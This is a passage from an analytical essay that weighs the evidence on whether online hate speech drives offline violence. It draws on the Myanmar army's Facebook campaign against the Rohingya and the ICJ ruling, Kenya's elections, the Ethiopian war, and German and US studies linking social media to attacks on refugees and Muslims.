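Propaganda contributed to the operation if the army would have committed less violence without it. It could have contributed by bringing in extra attackers, winning public approval, or protecting the killers from punishment.

The judges found that Myanmar had done nothing to hold back civilians who attacked Rohingya alongside its forces. Johnson (2026), in *Myanmar's Rohingya People Called 'Muslim Dogs' Before Attacks, ICJ Hears*, reports that a lawyer for The Gambia, which brought the case, described to the court a Facebook video from August 2017. In it, a soldier said that the troops had come to clear the villages where "those animals" lived, and urged his listeners to carry a sword if they could. He seems to have been talking to people in front of him, so Facebook may only have spread an appeal he had already made in person.

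However, the army did not depend on volunteers. New America points out that the worst atrocities took place in areas where Rohingya made up up to 91 per cent of the population, far from most of the people who shared hateful posts. Few Buddhists lived there for the army to recruit.

There is better evidence that the public approved. Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar and the Rohingya* describes the "hysteria" of late 2017, when social media users responded defiantly to foreign condemnation. The New America essay accepts that hateful posts led people to excuse and even praise the army's conduct, but argues that the army did not have to answer to public opinion. If that is right, the army could have carried out the operation without public approval.

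The army put up to 700 people to work on the covert operation, which suggests it thought the work was useful. But it may have valued the operation for its effect on the army's general standing at home. The operation began years before 2017, and an elected government under Aung San Suu Kyi took office in 2016. Generals who wanted to keep their power alongside that government had good reason to look indispensable.

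Public approval might matter more after the killing, because people who think the army saved the country are unlikely to demand trials. The judges found, by eleven votes to four, that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible. Yet the earlier expulsions apparently had no serious consequences for the commanders either, and the authorities had other ways to avoid scrutiny, such as jailing two Reuters journalists who had documented the massacre of ten Rohingya.

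The formula for a single actor gives a rough idea of how much these routes could matter. With σ close to zero, as in any seizure of land, cheaper speech can increase violence only by saving the army money. If propaganda made up 3 per cent of the cost of the operation, probably an overestimate for 700 staff, and ε were 1.5, even a 90 per cent fall in the cost of speech would raise violence by only about 4 per cent. If Facebook added much more than that, it did so by changing what soldiers, civilians or ministers were willing to do or tolerate, which the formula leaves out.

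There is also no sign that online speech replaced force. The army kept up its Facebook campaign while it was burning villages. An army that can terrify people with posts might in principle burn fewer villages, and nobody can observe how many this one would have burned without them. But the number is unlikely to have been much higher, because the elasticity of substitution between speech and force (σ) is close to zero.

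### How much Facebook added

In March 2018 the chairman of the UN fact-finding mission told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. News reports repeated this claim for years, among them AP's *'Kill more': Facebook fails to detect hate against Myanmar's Rohingya muslim minority* (2022). The mission's final report, published that September, was more cautious. Its members had "no doubt" that hate speech had significantly increased tension and created a climate in which people might be more receptive to calls for violence. They called the role of social media "significant", but asked for an independent study of how far Facebook posts and messages had increased discrimination and violence, which suggests that they did not consider the question settled.

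Amnesty International (2022) made a stronger claim, that the algorithms of Meta, Facebook's parent company, "substantially contributed" to the atrocities. Facebook orders the posts in a user's feed partly by how likely the user is to react to them, comment on them or share them. Posts that make people angry or afraid draw more of these responses, so the system shows them to more people, whose responses spread them further. Amnesty International says that Meta knew its systems were spreading anti-Rohingya material this way. On this account, Facebook helped the army in a way a state newspaper could not, by showing the army's posts to many people who did not follow its pages.

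Amnesty's conclusion holds only if Facebook's ranking increased exposure to incitement and that exposure increased violence. The first claim is plausible given how the ranking system works, but the second is much harder to establish. A hierarchical army did most of the killing, and its soldiers could act on orders regardless of what was in their feeds.

The sceptics also doubt that the extra exposure changed opinion much. New America argues that Facebook did not bring fringe views into the mainstream in Myanmar, because mainstream views were already racist. In 2016 the state-backed Global New Light of Myanmar published a veiled reference to the Rohingya as "detestable human fleas", and state and private media called them terrorists throughout the operations. Lee (2019), in *Extreme Speech in Myanmar*, finds that the newspaper influenced the violent stories about the Rohingya that circulated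 on social media. *Dangerous Speech, Anti-Muslim Violence, and Facebook in Myanmar* adds that many Buddhists trusted the monks who led the nationalist movement, and that older state propaganda had made anti-Muslim stories sound familiar. People who heard the message from newspapers, monks and officials would have kept hearing it without Facebook.

The New America essay appeared six months before the Times exposed the army's covert operation. It treated the people who posted hate and the soldiers who killed as largely separate groups, but the army's pages show that they overlapped far more than that. The discovery still supports the essay's main point, that the attacks were a planned army campaign and not the work of a mob stirred up online. Douek cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar began with the military. She doubts that anyone can know how much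 of the remaining third ordinary users would have written without the army's encouragement.

Counts of hate speech may also leave out some posts that mattered. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024) argues that most analyses define the causal question too narrowly because they consider only how posts portrayed the Rohingya. For instance, a post that portrayed soldiers as heroes could have helped the army without mentioning the Rohingya, but would not be among the IIMM's 10,485 items.

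The sceptics are more convincing about the 2017 operation itself, since the army had the troops and the plan and had carried out similar expulsions twice before Facebook existed. They are less convincing about the civilians who joined in and the lack of any accountability afterwards, because both depended on what people outside the army believed. The army drove out about three times as many people in 2016 and 2017 as in 1991, but expulsions decades apart differ in too many ways for that comparison to isolate the effect of Facebook. Studies of mobile coverage in Myanmar and of the 2021 internet shutdown come closer to doing so.

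### Hate speech since the 2021 coup

Facebook's 2018 removals made the platform harder for the army to use but did not end covert campaigns by the security forces. DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) describes at least three pages, including "Anti Terrorist News", that Facebook took down and attributed to members of the police.

A year after the army's February 2021 coup, the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's checks by submitting eight advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya. AP reported that Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before they could run.

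The Rohingya are still the main target of online hate in the country, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*. The group tracked more than 600 hate posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok, beginning after Facebook announced that it would reduce some of its moderation. Facebook deleted half of the posts the group tracked on its platform. Most of the others stayed up even after Human Rights Myanmar reported them and appealed. Deleting half is a weak deterrent to an organised campaign, which can keep the same number of posts online by publishing about twice as many. The group counted posts, not attacks, so its findings don't show how much violence the posts cause.

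### The court cases

Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the judgment against Myanmar is final. The judges used the army's Facebook posts as circumstantial evidence that it intended to destroy the Rohingya. They also found that the army's hate speech, together with a history of discriminatory laws, had created "an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". This finding does not show how many deaths the posts added.

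The Gambia had also accused Myanmar of direct and public incitement to genocide, and the court rejected this claim by fourteen votes to one. Solomon reports that the judges accepted that the posts encouraged violence and hatred, but were not satisfied that the posts directly called for genocide or were made with the specific intent to destroy the group. The offence does not depend on what the speech leads to, so this ruling does not mean that the posts had no effect. The judges found genocidal intent in the operation as a whole but not in the posts, which is compatible with the view that the Facebook campaign served the army's wider political ends, although the legal test for incitement is strict.

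The six judges who dissented on genocide accepted that the army had committed serious abuses. But they thought the army might have meant to drive the Rohingya out or punish them collectively, and so did not see intent to destroy them as the only reasonable explanation.

The court ordered Myanmar to investigate those suspected of genocide and prosecute them where warranted. Myanmar must also pay compensation and let the Rohingya return safely, and it has two years to report on the restitution it has made and the compensation it proposes. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment".

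Rohingya refugees sued Meta for $150 billion in late 2021, but their case failed in the United States. According to the Lemkin Institute's *US Court Dismisses Rohingya Hate Speech Lawsuit Against Meta*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act barred the claims. That law protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The panel therefore did not have to decide whether Facebook had contributed to the killings.

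## Kenya's elections since 2007 and other African evidence

Kenya, unlike Myanmar, allows a comparison across elections. It holds a general election about every five years, and many of the same leaders and ethnic rivalries return each time while the means of spreading political messages change. More than 1,100 people died in violence after the December 2007 election. Many more Kenyans were online for the next three elections, and far fewer people died after each.

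| Election | Main channels | Evidence of incitement | Deaths | Who killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Bulk text messages, vernacular radio, email, blogs | Official inquiries describe hate speech throughout the campaign | About 1,100 to 1,500, after the vote | Ethnic militias, crowds and police |
| 2013 | Facebook, Twitter, text messages | Monitors collected over 7,000 hateful statements online | At least 19 on polling day; 430 to 500 in clashes over the previous year or so | Separatists on polling day; mostly rival communities before it |
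| 2017 | WhatsApp, Facebook, Twitter, text messages | Ethnic threats on social media; government list of 176 accounts | Closer to 2013 than to 2007 | In Nairobi after the August vote, mostly police |
| 2022 | Facebook, WhatsApp | About 88,000 hateful Facebook posts in 2019–20 | No mass killing | No large-scale killing by crowds or police |

Election violence in Kenya predates mobile phones. Mutahi and Kimari (2017), in *The Impact of Social Media and Digital Technology on Electoral Violence*, report that about 1,500 people died around the 1992 election and more than 1,500 around the 1997 one, when politicians sponsored militias to drive out communities that leaned towards the opposition. The 2002 election was the calmest of the multiparty era up to then. Deaths therefore fell steeply between 1997 and 2002 without social media playing a part, and rose steeply again by 2007, when few Kenyans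 used it.

### Text messages and radio in 2007–08

The violence began when officials declared the presidential result on 30 December 2007. Mutahi and Kimari describe spontaneous protests, followed by organised attacks by Kalenjin militias on Kikuyu and allied communities in the Rift Valley. The Mungiki, an illegal Kikuyu armed group, took revenge in the town of Naivasha and in Nairobi's slums. Police also used excessive force, mainly in Nyanza, in western Kenya.

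Hateful messages spread by bulk text, email and blogs, as well as by radio stations broadcasting in ethnic languages. The Institute of Development Studies' *Using Digital and Social Media to Monitor and Reduce Violence* (2017) adds that the internal security minister banned live broadcasts after the result was announced, so texts became people's main way to follow events. Some senders used them to call for peace and others to incite attacks. Mutahi and Kimari conclude that the technology was a conduit for the violence and not a cause. The inquiries they draw on recorded what people sent and heard, but not whether it moved anyone to attack, and iHub concedes that few cases of hate speech leading to violence in 2007–08 are documented.

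Police killings make the link even harder to establish. Human Rights Watch's *High Stakes* (2013) cites the official commission of inquiry, which found that police killed more than 90 per cent of the roughly 115 people who died in Nyanza. Incitement against a rival ethnic group does little to explain those deaths, although messages may have helped bring protesters onto the streets.

The best-known allegation of incitement concerns Joshua Arap Sang, who presented the morning show on Kass FM, a Kalenjin-language station. iHub says that he used code to tell listeners where and when to attack supporters of the rival party, which would have helped them coordinate. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tried him for crimes against humanity alongside William Ruto, by then Kenya's deputy president. In April 2016 the judges voted two to one to end the case. Both judges in the majority thought the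 evidence too weak to convict, and one of them would have declared a mistrial because of interference with witnesses. They did not acquit the two men, and prosecutors remained free to bring a new case, so the court never decided whether Sang's broadcasts had directed attacks.

### What the death counts for 2013 cover

iHub calls the March 2013 election generally peaceful. Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Polarising Content and Hate Speech Ahead of Kenya's 2022 Elections* says that violence around the same election killed 430 people. The two descriptions cover different periods.

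The institute's footnote for the 430 deaths cites *High Stakes* and a blog post. Human Rights Watch published *High Stakes* on 7 February 2013, almost a month before the vote, so its figures exclude deaths on or after polling day. *High Stakes* reports more than 477 deaths in clashes between communities in 2012 and early 2013. The figure of 430 is probably an earlier or narrower version of that count. About 180 of the dead were killed in fighting between Pokomo farmers and Orma herders in Tana River county, near the coast. Other estimates of the pre-election toll range from at least 300 to more than 500.

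Researchers disagree about how many of these deaths to attribute to the election. Burchard and Djak (2013), in *Elections and Electoral Violence in Kenya*, treat violence before the vote as electoral, meant to intimidate and displace people, and name Tana River as a likely site. Human Rights Watch gives more weight to local causes there. Both communities told its researchers that the police had failed to protect them and they had taken justice into their own hands.

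On polling day in 2013, separatists with machetes attacked police in Mombasa and at least 19 people died, PBS reported, while voting elsewhere was mostly orderly. Unrest after the Supreme Court upheld the presidential result was limited to parts of Kisumu and Nairobi. The 2007–08 toll of 1,100 or more covers the weeks after the vote, while the toll of 430 covers roughly the year before the 2013 vote, so comparing them understates how much calmer the aftermath was in 2013.

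Many Kenyans still reject the word "peaceful" for the 2013 election. *Elections and Violent Conflict in Kenya* (Elder, Stigant and Claes, 2014) reports on discussions held in ten counties in late 2013, where people described a "tense calm" with widespread threats, hate speech and bribery. One participant said the election was peaceful only if violence meant bloodshed alone. If threats count as violence, the fall between 2007 and 2013 is smaller.

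### What Umati found

Umati, Swahili for "crowd", was a project by iHub and Ushahidi, a Kenyan group that maps crises from citizens' reports. From about October 2012 to May 2013, its monitors spent eight hours a day reading Facebook, Twitter, blogs, forums and the comments on news sites. They read English, Swahili, Somali, the slang Sheng and the languages of four of Kenya's largest ethnic groups. They kept a statement if it attacked people as members of a group and either had one of Benesch's hallmarks or called for violent action.

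The monitors then scored each statement from one to three for the speaker's influence and from one to three for how inflammatory the words were. Any call to kill, beat or forcibly evict people scored three for inflammatory language. They rated such a call "moderately dangerous" if it came from a commenter with little influence and "extremely dangerous" if the speaker had more influence.

They collected over 7,000 statements, of which a quarter (about 1,750, or roughly seven a day) were calls to kill, beat or forcibly evict. About 90 per cent of the statements came from Facebook and 3 per cent from Twitter. Facebook had nearly three times as many Kenyan users as Twitter in 2016, too few to explain a thirtyfold gap. iHub attributes the gap partly to Kenyans on Twitter, who tend to ridicule anyone who posts something hateful until that person retracts it or closes the account. Ridicule punishes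 the person who posted, unlike the fines in the German law.

The quarter is a share only of the statements that monitors had already picked out as hateful, so it does not show how common calls to violence were among all posts. The total depended on how many hours the monitors worked and how alert they stayed, and iHub says it had to replace or retrain them every three to five months. The monitors did not cover text messages or WhatsApp groups. The project concluded that online hate speech cannot by itself serve as a warning of violence and is more useful as a glimpse of what Kenyans say to each other offline.

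### Why this looks like displacement

Umati found plenty of incitement, and few people died after the vote. Some Kenyans told Elder and colleagues that violence had been pushed into the private and virtual sphere. But participants also said that people were plotting on social media to cause havoc, which sounds more like preparing for violence than replacing it. They mostly said mass violence had not returned because of fear and the memory of 2007–08.

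Online hatred very probably grew between the two elections, since far more people were online, but nobody had counted it in 2007 with Umati's method, so the size of the increase is unknown. Several other changes between the elections could each have reduced violence.

Political alliances changed most visibly. The fiercest fighting in the Rift Valley in 2007–08 was between Kalenjin and Kikuyu. In 2013 Uhuru Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, ran for president with Ruto, a Kalenjin, as his deputy. Human Rights Watch had found the two communities still mistrustful, and elders said both had acquired guns, yet the fighting did not return. The offline warning signs were as misleading as the online ones. *Ethnic Parties Political Coalitions and Electoral Violence* (2014) uses such coalitions to explain why violence rose and fell across Kenya's five presidential elections from 1992 to 2013.

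Kenya's 2010 constitution gave parties that lost the presidency other offices to win and a court in which to challenge the result. It created 47 counties with their own governors, and *Kenya's 2013 Election* records that the alliance that lost the presidency won more governorships than the winning alliance. The losing candidate, Raila Odinga, challenged the result in the Supreme Court, which ruled within 14 days. Mutahi and Kimari add that the state deployed 99,000 police officers on polling day, and that the ICC cases against Kenyatta, Ruto and Sang deterred politicians from organising violence.

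Bulk text messages, a main channel for incitement in 2007, also became harder to use for that purpose. Before the 2013 vote, Kenya's communications regulator made providers screen them, and mobile companies blocked an estimated 300,000 a day that they suspected of hate speech, according to the Institute of Development Studies. No public body reviewed those decisions, so nobody knows how many of the texts were harmless. If the blocking reduced violence, incitement and violence would be complements, because violence fell when incitement became harder. But posting on Facebook had meanwhile become easier, which could have either increased or reduced violence. The fall in deaths is therefore consistent with both displacement and amplification.

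A better test, which none of these studies runs, would compare counties to see whether violence fell most where internet access had grown fastest, after accounting for alliances and policing.

### 2017 and 2022

In 2017 the Supreme Court annulled Kenyatta's re-election over procedural irregularities and ordered a new vote. ACLED's *Kenya November 2017 Update* (2017) found a notable spike in violent and other political events after the ruling but a proportionally smaller increase in deaths, and judged the year closer to 2013 than to 2007. Associated Press' *A look at Kenya's recent history of deadly election unrest* describes deadly violence before the ruling, within a day of the first result in August.

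The Institute for Strategic Dialogue says police carried out extrajudicial killings and beatings during protests in 2017, but gives no total. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch jointly documented at least 33 deaths in Nairobi after the August vote and attributed most of them to the police. Their count covers only Nairobi, so it does not show what share of all deaths that year the police caused. Still, if police did most of the killing, online hatred between ethnic groups was probably not its main cause.

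Much of the incitement had by then moved to places that monitors could not see. People photographed hate leaflets and shared the pictures on WhatsApp. The Institute of Development Studies reports that politicians spoke more carefully in public after the state's National Cohesion and Integration Commission summoned some of them over alleged incitement, although the commission had not successfully prosecuted anyone for hate speech by June 2017. The institute thinks people may be less cautious in closed groups of friends and neighbours. Pressure on public speech can push incitement into private channels without reducing it, and an observer who watches only rallies or public posts would wrongly conclude that it had declined.

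Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected about 1.07 million public Facebook posts written between May 2019 and May 2020 that contained any of 371 keywords. With the help of language software, they classed 87,950 as hateful or extremist. Half of the 33,750 posts they studied more closely came from three large discussion groups, whose members mostly discussed politics peacefully. The institute warned that hostility between ethnic groups might escalate into violence if nobody addressed it. Ruto narrowly beat Odinga in the August 2022 election, the Supreme Court upheld the result, and no mass violence followed.

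That is another case of many hateful posts without mass killing, but the posts were at least two years old when Kenyans voted. Some keywords were also broad. The "politically intolerant" category included "evict kikuyus" but also the hashtag "#despotsmustgo", which isn't necessarily a threat. The total can't be compared with Umati's 7,000 because software can sort far more posts than a handful of monitors can read.

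### Forecasting violence from leaders' tweets

Mahony, Albrecht and Sensoy (2019), in *The relationship between influential actors' language and violence*, looked for a link between the two over time within Kenya. They asked experts to name the country's 30 most influential people and collected 6,100 tweets that those people posted from 2012 to 2017. Software scored the tweets for positive, negative and violent language by counting words from fixed lists. The researchers combined the scores with ACLED's daily records of riots, attacks on civilians and other events.

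They trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the data for 2012 to 2015 and tested it on 2016 and 2017. The model used the previous 30 days of data to predict whether average deaths over a coming period would be at least 25 per cent above the long-run average. Accuracy approached 85 per cent for forecasts 100 to 125 days ahead and was best overall between 50 and 150 days. The model failed at forecasts only five or ten days ahead.

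An accuracy of 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because if deaths stayed below the threshold in 80 per cent of periods, a program that always predicted calm would be right 80 per cent of the time. The test covered two years, which contain only about seven separate 100-day periods, so the daily predictions overlap heavily and are not independent. The threshold was also based on average deaths over the whole data set, including the years the program was supposed to predict.

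The researchers did not report how well the program would do without the tweets. It also received ACLED's records of past violence, which may account for much of its success. The 30 people posted fewer than three tweets a day between them, and the method missed local organisers, coded language and the small private meetings that matter a great deal in Kenyan politics. Mahony and colleagues say they tested for association, not causation.

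They suggest that leaders' language may affect violence only after a delay. Language that helps a crowd gather should work within days, so a delay of two to five months would fit a slower change in what people find acceptable. It would also fit the political calendar, since leaders sharpen their tone as a campaign begins and deaths rise around the vote, whether or not the tweets have any effect. *AI can help trace language to violence*, a World Bank blog post that Mahony wrote with two colleagues, repeats the 85 per cent figure and calls the relationship significant, but leaves out the caveat about causation.

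### The evidence from the rest of Africa

Kenya is one of the better-studied cases in Africa. In *Deciphering Digital Hate* (2023), Stremlau, McGeer and Straub reviewed the research on African countries and found limited evidence of a direct link between online speech and violence. They point to longer-term historical and economic causes of conflict and urge caution in blaming online hate speech.

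*Online speech and offline violence* (Stremlau, 2022) reports a database search covering the previous ten years of work in several disciplines. The search found more than 25,000 texts, of which about a dozen met the inclusion criteria. Those publications generally argued that the spread of mobile phones and internet access was leading to violence, but did not make clear how. Most assumed from the start that communication technology has great influence on African societies.

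A dozen publications cannot rule out an effect, since they would probably miss it if online incitement raised violence by 5 per cent in some districts. The review is stronger evidence against confident claims that social media drives wars in Africa, because an effect that large should be easier to find.

Stremlau compares these claims with older ones about radio. Scott Straus, a political scientist, interviewed people who took part in the Rwandan genocide and compared the timing of broadcasts with outbreaks of killing. He concluded that radio could not explain how most of the violence began or why most killers took part. It did spur a small number of people and incidents, and it reinforced what many had already heard from others. This effect is much smaller than the image of petrol spread across the country suggests.

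Audiences also interpret messages in ways that speakers don't intend. In Ethiopia's 2005 election, the government let the opposition debate on national radio. Many farmers cared less about the arguments than about the government letting its enemies mock it. They took this as a sign of weakness, expected a new ruler, and wanted to be on that ruler's side. In Somalia, where warlords have run radio stations for decades, Stremlau thinks listeners have become skilled at working out who owns a station and what the owner wants. A call to violence may therefore have less effect where people have heard many, and more where open hostility is new and people take it as a sign that the authorities have stopped punishing it.

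### Facebook and the war in Ethiopia

War broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which controlled the northern region of Tigray. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents, testified in 2021 that the company was "literally fanning ethnic violence" there. According to the leaked files, Facebook had staff or systems for only two of the more than 50 languages spoken in Ethiopia, and it removed as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech. Facebook had said that it proactively removed more than 90 per cent, but that figure covered only the hate speech it had identified.

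Stremlau accepts that moderation was poor and hate speech was pervasive, but doubts that we can infer much from this about what caused the killing. The prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, publicly compared the enemy to a weed that Ethiopians should remove together, and soldiers, officials and Ethiopians abroad spread hatred online and offline. Facebook carried messages that people could also hear from their own government, much as in Myanmar. Tigrayans also had long internet shutdowns, so many people living where the war was fought could not have read the posts at the time.

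Posts could have mattered more away from the front. The authorities arrested Tigrayans, often indiscriminately, and people targeted their businesses. Neighbours and local officials may have needed encouragement to take part, whereas soldiers needed only orders. Stremlau's essay doesn't try to separate this violence from the fighting at the front.

In December 2022 claimants filed a $2 billion lawsuit against Meta in Kenya, where the company had a moderation office. They argue that hundreds of thousands of people died because Meta failed to control hateful posts and its algorithm promoted them. One claimant is the son of a man killed in the conflict, and tracing one killing to particular posts should be easier than tracing a whole war to them. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case. At trial, the court would have to address whether the posts contributed to deaths,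 a question that American courts never reached in the Rohingya refugees' case.

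## Hate posts and hate crimes in Europe and the United States

Economists and criminologists in Europe and the United States usually compare thousands of places and weeks to see whether attacks are more common where or when people saw more hateful posts. They can do this because police forces and charities there record hate crimes by date and place. This method can detect effects too small to notice in a single case, but it can't show which attacks the posts caused, whereas a court that hears the Ethiopian claims will have to connect particular posts to particular deaths.

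### Which comes first

The simplest studies compare the timing of online and offline hate. In *Hate in the Machine*, Williams and colleagues found that hateful tweets about race and religion in London rose and fell together with racially and religiously aggravated crime over eight months in 2013 and 2014. This link did not depend on trigger events. Wiedlitzka and colleagues object in *Hate in Word and Deed* that the data are old and that eight months is short for this kind of analysis.

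In their own study, anti-Islamic posts followed offline incidents, a pattern they call "compound retaliation". News of an attack adds to existing hostility and makes people feel freer to express hatred online. The two London studies need not contradict each other, because one covers hatred of several racial and religious groups and the other covers only hatred of Muslims.

Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online*, studied 13 attacks in Western countries in which Arabs or Muslims were the perpetrators or victims, including the attack on a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016 and the shooting at a Quebec City mosque a month later. They used a long list of search terms to collect more than 150 million messages from Twitter and Reddit over 19 months. For each attack, they estimated how many messages of each type people would have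 posted without it and compared that with the number they did post. The attacks tended to increase hate speech, particularly messages that directly advocated violence.

Olteanu and colleagues conclude that fears of a feedback loop between offline violence and online hate are well founded. But they measured only how violence affected online speech, not whether the additional calls for violence led to more violence.

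Timing can prove that a post did not cause an earlier attack, but it proves little else. A post and a later attack may have the same cause, with the attack taking longer to carry out. Someone can tweet within a minute of hearing bad news, but might need two days to buy petrol and find a refugee hostel. Anger at the news would then produce tweets on Monday and arson on Wednesday, even if the arsonist never opened Twitter. Posts could also cause harm even if they tend to follow attacks, because a time-series test measures effects after fairly short delays and would miss a change in norms that took a year.

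An experiment could in principle show how hate posts affect hate crimes, but Founta and Specia (2021) point out in *A Survey of Online Hate Speech through the Causal Lens* that it would mean deliberately exposing people to toxic material. Researchers have therefore looked for chance events that changed what people saw online.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them became common. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) used a log of anti-refugee incidents kept by the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and the refugee organisation Pro Asyl. It lists 3,335 incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds were damage to refugee homes, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. Müller and Schwarz grouped the incidents by week and municipality, covering 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks.

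Figures on Facebook use existed only for whole federal states, so the researchers used the Facebook page of the far-right AfD as a substitute. The AfD had more followers than any other German party, let users post directly on its page and, unlike other parties, set no explicit rules of conduct. The researchers found 93,806 people who had posted, commented or liked something there, and recorded the home towns of the 39,632 who had made theirs public. They measured a town's exposure as the number of these users relative to its population, on average about three per 10,000 people.

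They also needed a measure of how heated the topic was in each week, and counted the posts on the page that contained the German word for refugee. There were as few as 2 in some weeks and as many as 259 in others. They then estimated

attacks per refugee = β × (AfD users per head × refugee posts that week) + town effect + week effect + controls

The town effect removes permanent differences between towns, such as the presence of a strong neo-Nazi group. The week effect removes anything that raises attacks equally everywhere, such as national news. β then measures whether attacks rise more in towns with many AfD users when the page carries more hate posts.

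The cities of Bochum and Hannover differ by about one standard deviation in AfD users per head. The estimate implies that between a quiet week and a heated one with about 123 more posts, attacks increase more in the city with more users, and that the extra increase equals about 35 per cent of the average attack rate.

The number of AfD users on Facebook may simply show where the far right is strong, and far-right people might react to news about refugees with or without Facebook. To test this, Müller and Schwarz controlled for up to 29 other characteristics of each town and let each matter more in heated weeks. These included votes for the neo-Nazi NPD, murders by neo-Nazis since 1990, newspaper sales and the number of letters residents once wrote to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*. With all these controls, the estimate fell by about a quarter but remained statistically significant. The AfD's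 vote share had no significant link of its own once they accounted for the party's Facebook users.

The measure of local use relies on few users per town. In a town of 10,000, one more user raises it by a third of the national average. If such errors are random, they would usually make an effect look smaller than it is. A more serious problem is that attacks might have led people to join the page. The study therefore also measured local use before the refugee crisis and left each town's own posts out of the national count. Neither change affected the results much.

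They also wanted a measure of Facebook use unrelated to politics, so they used the German page for Nutella, a chocolate spread popular in every region and social class. They found the home towns of 21,915 of its users. Towns with many Nutella users per head also had more attacks in weeks when the AfD page had many posts about refugees. The measure is unusual and covers only about five users in the average town, but it is hard to see why liking Nutella would go with hostility to refugees.

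Other checks also suggest that refugee posts mattered. Posts about Muslims or the European Union on the same page did not predict attacks on refugees. The link was also weaker during the 2016 European football championship, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, when other news drew attention away from refugees. But the championship may also have reduced attacks by keeping some young men in front of the television.

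The researchers stress that the link holds for violent crimes and not for incidents at demonstrations, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. The estimate for demonstrations is positive and larger than the one for arson, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* changed considerably between drafts. The first, from 2017, covered Germany and the United States together, and its abstract said that the effect "decreases with internet outages". The 2019 abstract made the stronger claim that Facebook and internet outages "fully undo" the link. Müller and Schwarz dropped that phrase from the abstract in June 2020. They also added a comparison of right-wing posts with news reports, which found the posts narrower in content and more loaded. The journal version, published in 2021, kept the central claim that social media can spread violent crime.

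### When the connection failed

The outages are the strongest part of the German study because they have nothing to do with local politics. Müller and Schwarz identified eight large Facebook outages from newspaper reports. They identified local internet outages from complaints to the technology site Heise Online. Of those that lasted at least 24 hours, they kept the 25% with the most complaints relative to population. This gave them 313 cases of a town losing much of its internet access in a given week.

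Residents could have switched to their phones during internet outages, but the researchers found significantly fewer posts and comments on the AfD page from the affected towns. Attacks on refugees were about 70 per cent lower during outages. Attacks rose with the number of posts about refugees on the national page, except in towns that were offline.

The researchers also checked whether chance could explain the result. They invented 500 random sets of 313 outages, and 97 per cent of these sets gave a weaker result than the real outages did.

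Yet this estimate is based on very few attacks. The log has 3,335 attacks in about 496,000 combinations of town and week, or roughly one for every 150, so we would expect about two attacks in 313 combinations. A fall of 70 per cent would mean one or two fewer attacks. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate is per refugee and gives some attacks more weight than others, but it suggests that 70 per cent could easily be much too high or too low.

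The Facebook failures affected the whole country in about nine of the 111 weeks. Roughly 270 attacks would normally occur in that many weeks, which is a much firmer basis for an estimate. In those weeks, heated posts were no longer associated with more attacks in towns with many AfD users. But the sample of weeks is small, and any of them might have been unusual for another reason. Facebook failures also usually last hours, while the study treats the whole week as affected, so a large effect would be surprising.

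The internet outages cover many places but very few attacks, while the Facebook outages cover many attacks but very few weeks. Their results agree, which is reassuring because chance would have to explain both. An internet outage also cuts off much more than Facebook, including news sites and email, but the researchers found that outages made no further difference in areas with high general internet use once they accounted for social media use.

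### If posting replaced attacking

The outages also allow a test of venting. If posting replaces some attacks, an outage should raise them, and so should the evenings it frees. Against this, an outage removes whatever incitement people would have read. The total is

effect of an outage on attacks = outlet lost + time freed − incitement lost

The first two terms, losing an outlet and gaining free time, increase attacks, and the third, losing incitement, reduces them. Attacks fell, so the third effect must have been larger than the other two combined. This does not rule out a venting effect. If the first two effects together increased attacks by 10 per cent of their original number, losing incitement must have reduced them by 80 per cent of that number to produce the measured 70 per cent fall.

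The test is too weak to detect a moderate venting effect. If the internet outages had raised attacks by half, there would have been about three instead of two. The test also covers only days, and a person who has posted every night for years may not look for another outlet in the first week offline.

Müller and Schwarz also found that, among towns with similar numbers of AfD users, the link between posts and attacks was stronger where those users liked and commented far more. If posting calmed people down, the link should have been weaker there. This is a rougher test, though, because people who comment a lot may just be angrier, and might have been even more dangerous without Facebook.

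Researchers can apply the same reasoning to government-ordered shutdowns in India, although these are responses to events and server failures are not.

### Twitter in the United States and VKontakte in Russia

Outages last only a few days, so to study the effects of years of access, researchers need places that adopted a platform earlier or more widely for reasons unrelated to hatred. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found such a reason in Twitter's history.

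Twitter took off at South by Southwest, a music and technology festival in Texas, in March 2007, when the number of daily tweets tripled. People who joined around the time of the festival brought Twitter to their home counties, and those counties still have more users. The researchers compared them with counties where followers of the festival had joined Twitter in earlier months. Interest in the festival was equal in both groups of counties, but only the first group got the extra boost in Twitter use.

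Anti-Muslim hate crimes in the United States doubled after the 2016 presidential primaries, in which Donald Trump campaigned partly against Muslims. Counties with Twitter use one standard deviation higher had a 32 per cent larger increase. An earlier version of the study behind this estimate, summarised by Founta and Specia, put the figure at 38 per cent. Before Trump's campaign, hate crimes had followed the same trend in counties with high and low Twitter use, so Twitter seems to have mattered only after a prominent politician made hostility to Muslims a national subject. The pattern for hate crimes against Hispanics, Trump's other frequent target, was similar but slightly weaker.

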